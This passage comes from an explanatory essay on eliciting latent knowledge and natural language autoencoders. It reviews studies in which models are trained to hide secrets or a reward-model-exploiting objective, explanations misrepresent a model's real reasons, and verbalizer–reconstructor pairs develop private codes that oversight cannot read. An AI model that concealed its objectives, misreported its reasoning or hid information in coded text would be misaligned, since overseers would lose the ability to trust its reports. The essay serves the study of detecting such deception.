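Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest now about a year old, on 7,000 such pairs from health, business and ethics. Scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is an advantage over asking people what they find helpful, because people in Palod and colleagues' experiment gave their highest ratings to arguments that a different model had written afterwards.

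Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five AI predictors to the wrong guess. The rate was 15.1% for one of the smallest models and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

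Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a translation was correct. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and is feeding the camera a recording. One reporter's answer is that the diamond is on the pedestal, and another's is that the camera shows a recording. An observer predicting the next minute of video will do equally well with either. The two answers lead to different predictions only if something interferes with the recording, such as a power cut to the thief's equipment, and somebody has to think to include that case.

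Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that whether such a test is valid depends on which related inputs it uses. They chose theirs from real datasets to keep them realistic, which makes sense for heart patients. But a realistic sample for the SmartVault would contain very few clever thefts. The human simulator would probably do well too, since anybody who has watched the video can predict the simulator's answers.

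### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can test whether a method extracts what a model represents by planting the knowledge themselves, so that they know the right answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers judged each extraction technique by whether it helped an AI auditor guess the secret. The techniques that worked best started a reply for the model and let it continue, without looking inside the model.

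*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a more demanding test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why.

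AI auditors that could read descriptions of the model's internal states sometimes identified this objective without access to the training data. Some of the descriptions named the Oxford study. The descriptions varied by layer, and those from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but not reward models. People also had to decide what counted as finding the objective, so two of the researchers graded 22 of the auditors' reports by hand and adjusted the AI grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs.

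Planted secrets are convenient because researchers write them in English, so the correct answer is already in human terms. For the same reason, these experiments test whether a method can overcome concealment, but hardly test whether it can translate an alien concept.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used knowledge that nobody had planted. Their texts had records of a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B identified these facts more accurately from descriptions of its own internal states than from the texts themselves, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. So the descriptions seem to have brought out information that the model had computed but couldn't or wouldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the texts alone, so these facts are not latent knowledge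 for every model.

The records give a blogger's actual age, which may differ from the age represented in the model's internal state. If it does, a faithful description of that state would be marked wrong, and a mistaken description that happened to give the actual age would be marked correct. The purpose of ELK is to find out what the model represents, so the faithful description should be the one marked correct.

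### Descriptions that rebuild the state

The descriptions in the last two experiments came from *natural language autoencoders*. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check a description of a model's internal state, because nobody knows what the state encodes. The method instead checks whether another model can rebuild the state from the description.

It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activations *h*, a list of numbers from one layer of the network, and writes a short text. The *reconstructor* receives only that text and produces its own list, *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². On a scale where always guessing the average *h* scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. No human has to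 endorse the texts, so a developer can run this on as many activations as the budget allows.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out the state. The text could still describe the state wrongly. In an invented example, the verbalizer writes "a quiet evening at the harbor" whenever the signal on the camera cable comes from a recording, and the reconstructor has learned the same convention. The reconstruction could be perfect, but a reader would learn nothing about the recording. As with the scrambled mapping of the diamond and the ruby, success on the measure does not settle what the text means.

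Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective doesn't require readable text. To keep the text readable, they first train both copies on summaries that another AI wrote, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. In some early runs without the first step, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. They found little sign of a hidden code in their finished systems, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

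The Alignment Research Center anticipated the problem in 2022, when it ran a contest for solutions to ELK. Several entries proposed rewarding a reporter for helping another AI guess the predictor's activations, which is close to how these autoencoders work. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter passes information to the other AI through its choice of phrasing or its answers to questions that people can't check.

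Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such private codes in small artificial systems where the true content of every state was known. In all five ordinary training runs, some statements were false but the reconstructor still relied on them. These false statements affected the original reconstructor's output 53–89% of the time, compared with 8–23% for a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's output. True statements stayed useful to both. A developer could look for private codes in other systems by swapping in a new reconstructor in the same way.

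Dingeto also changed single claims in descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a detectable difference to the reconstruction when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check on a topic that the state was known to encode, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the text's general theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to verify a particular claim. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and recurring claims.

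That advice is sensible for an auditor looking for hypotheses, but it doesn't help much with the vault. "The camera is showing a recording" is one specific claim, and a description that omitted it but got everything else right might score nearly as well. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder made for one model loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of it. This suggests that a good average score is weak evidence that the descriptions include whatever the retraining added.

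More training doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Briefly rewarding the verbalizer for statements that an AI judge could verify reduced false claims, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge could check only claims about the text the model was reading, which are the claims people least need help checking.

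Researchers can also test a description by using it to change the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 just before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, when the description of its internal state mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a state from each version, and used the difference between the two to alter the model's actual state. The model then ended the line on a different word about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house".

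This is better evidence than reconstruction alone, since the description led to a prediction that could have failed. But Šekrst and Geld point out that such a test does not establish what kind of state is involved. In a similar experiment, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in "even numbers are rewarded", and the model switched to odd numbers. The altered state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and the model would be expected to switch in each case. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not even call a description false when it mentions dogs and the text is a baking recipe, because the description might conceivably be true of the computation.

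Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its internal states. A simple detector could then catch false claims about those facts, even if someone had edited the descriptions to fool the reconstructor. However, the developer has to choose the facts in advance and supply their correct values during training. If "someone has tampered with the camera" were one of those facts, people would again have to label cases of tampering, including ones they can't detect.

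### Penalizing the wrong kind of reporter

Christiano and colleagues also consider looking for features of the human simulator's computation and penalizing them during training. The training signal would then depend on how a reporter works as well as what it answers, so the theorem about feedback on behavior alone doesn't rule this approach out.

*Simplicity* is an obvious feature to try, but it may not favor the direct translator when the predictor is large. The direct translator needs only a rule for each concept, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. As the predictor grows, though, the rules can get longer while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. In the Game of Life, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object. If the objects were a thousand times larger, the patterns would be too, but the simulator would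 still need only a model of how the objects behave.

Selecting for *speed* looks more promising, because the simulator has to work out what the video implies, while the translator can look up things that the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. The predictor computes the theft earlier and finishes the video at the very end, so a reporter that relies on the finished video should receive a larger penalty.

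Their counterexample is a careful thief who first hacks the camera so well that no clue will ever appear, and who will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the hack is in place, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is not yet settled. A bad reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. It therefore finishes before an honest reporter can, and the penalty favors it in the case where it is wrong.

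Checking answers across many cases might also expose a human simulator. Suppose an odd pattern of memory use gives a 49% chance of tampering, and the vault independently has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond will then look safe about half the time. People notice the pattern but don't understand it, and think that tampering and a successful defense each have a 1% chance. So whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator treats the two explanations as equally likely. Across all cases, it gives each a probability of about 25% and almost never reports both. If the two were independent, as people expect, both would happen about 6% of the time, so the missing overlap would reveal the simulator.

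A reporter could learn to fake the overlap, though. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. This approach also still relies on human judgment, since people have to say which patterns are implausible.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining the *reasons* for a reporter's consistency. People expect a diamond in the room at one minute to be there the next, and both reporters will usually give answers that fit. The translator's answers fit because the predictor has connected parts that track the diamond at each time, while the simulator's fit because it searches for a story people would find coherent. If a training method could detect this difference, it could favor reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. The researchers admit that the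 proposal is vague and that they don't have good answers to questions like what a reason is.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that interpretability research faces the same problem. If researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the diamond is in the room, they have to check that it doesn't just track whether people *think* the diamond is there. Its connections to other neurons might settle that. When the concept is spread across a huge computation, researchers also need a way to choose between rival interpretations. If they could fully define the checks that make one interpretation correct, they could use those checks to train a reporter, and might solve ELK. Without such a definition, methods that work on today's models may not work on stronger ones.

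Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they had only existing ideas to work with. They would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering. A faulty reporter will most likely give the answer people would give, so a lone warning deserves more weight than a reassuring majority. This requires only that one reporter flag each problem, and nobody has to know in advance which one. But the reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with each other. Christiano and colleagues expect the whole approach to fail for models large enough to run their own search or learning processes internally.
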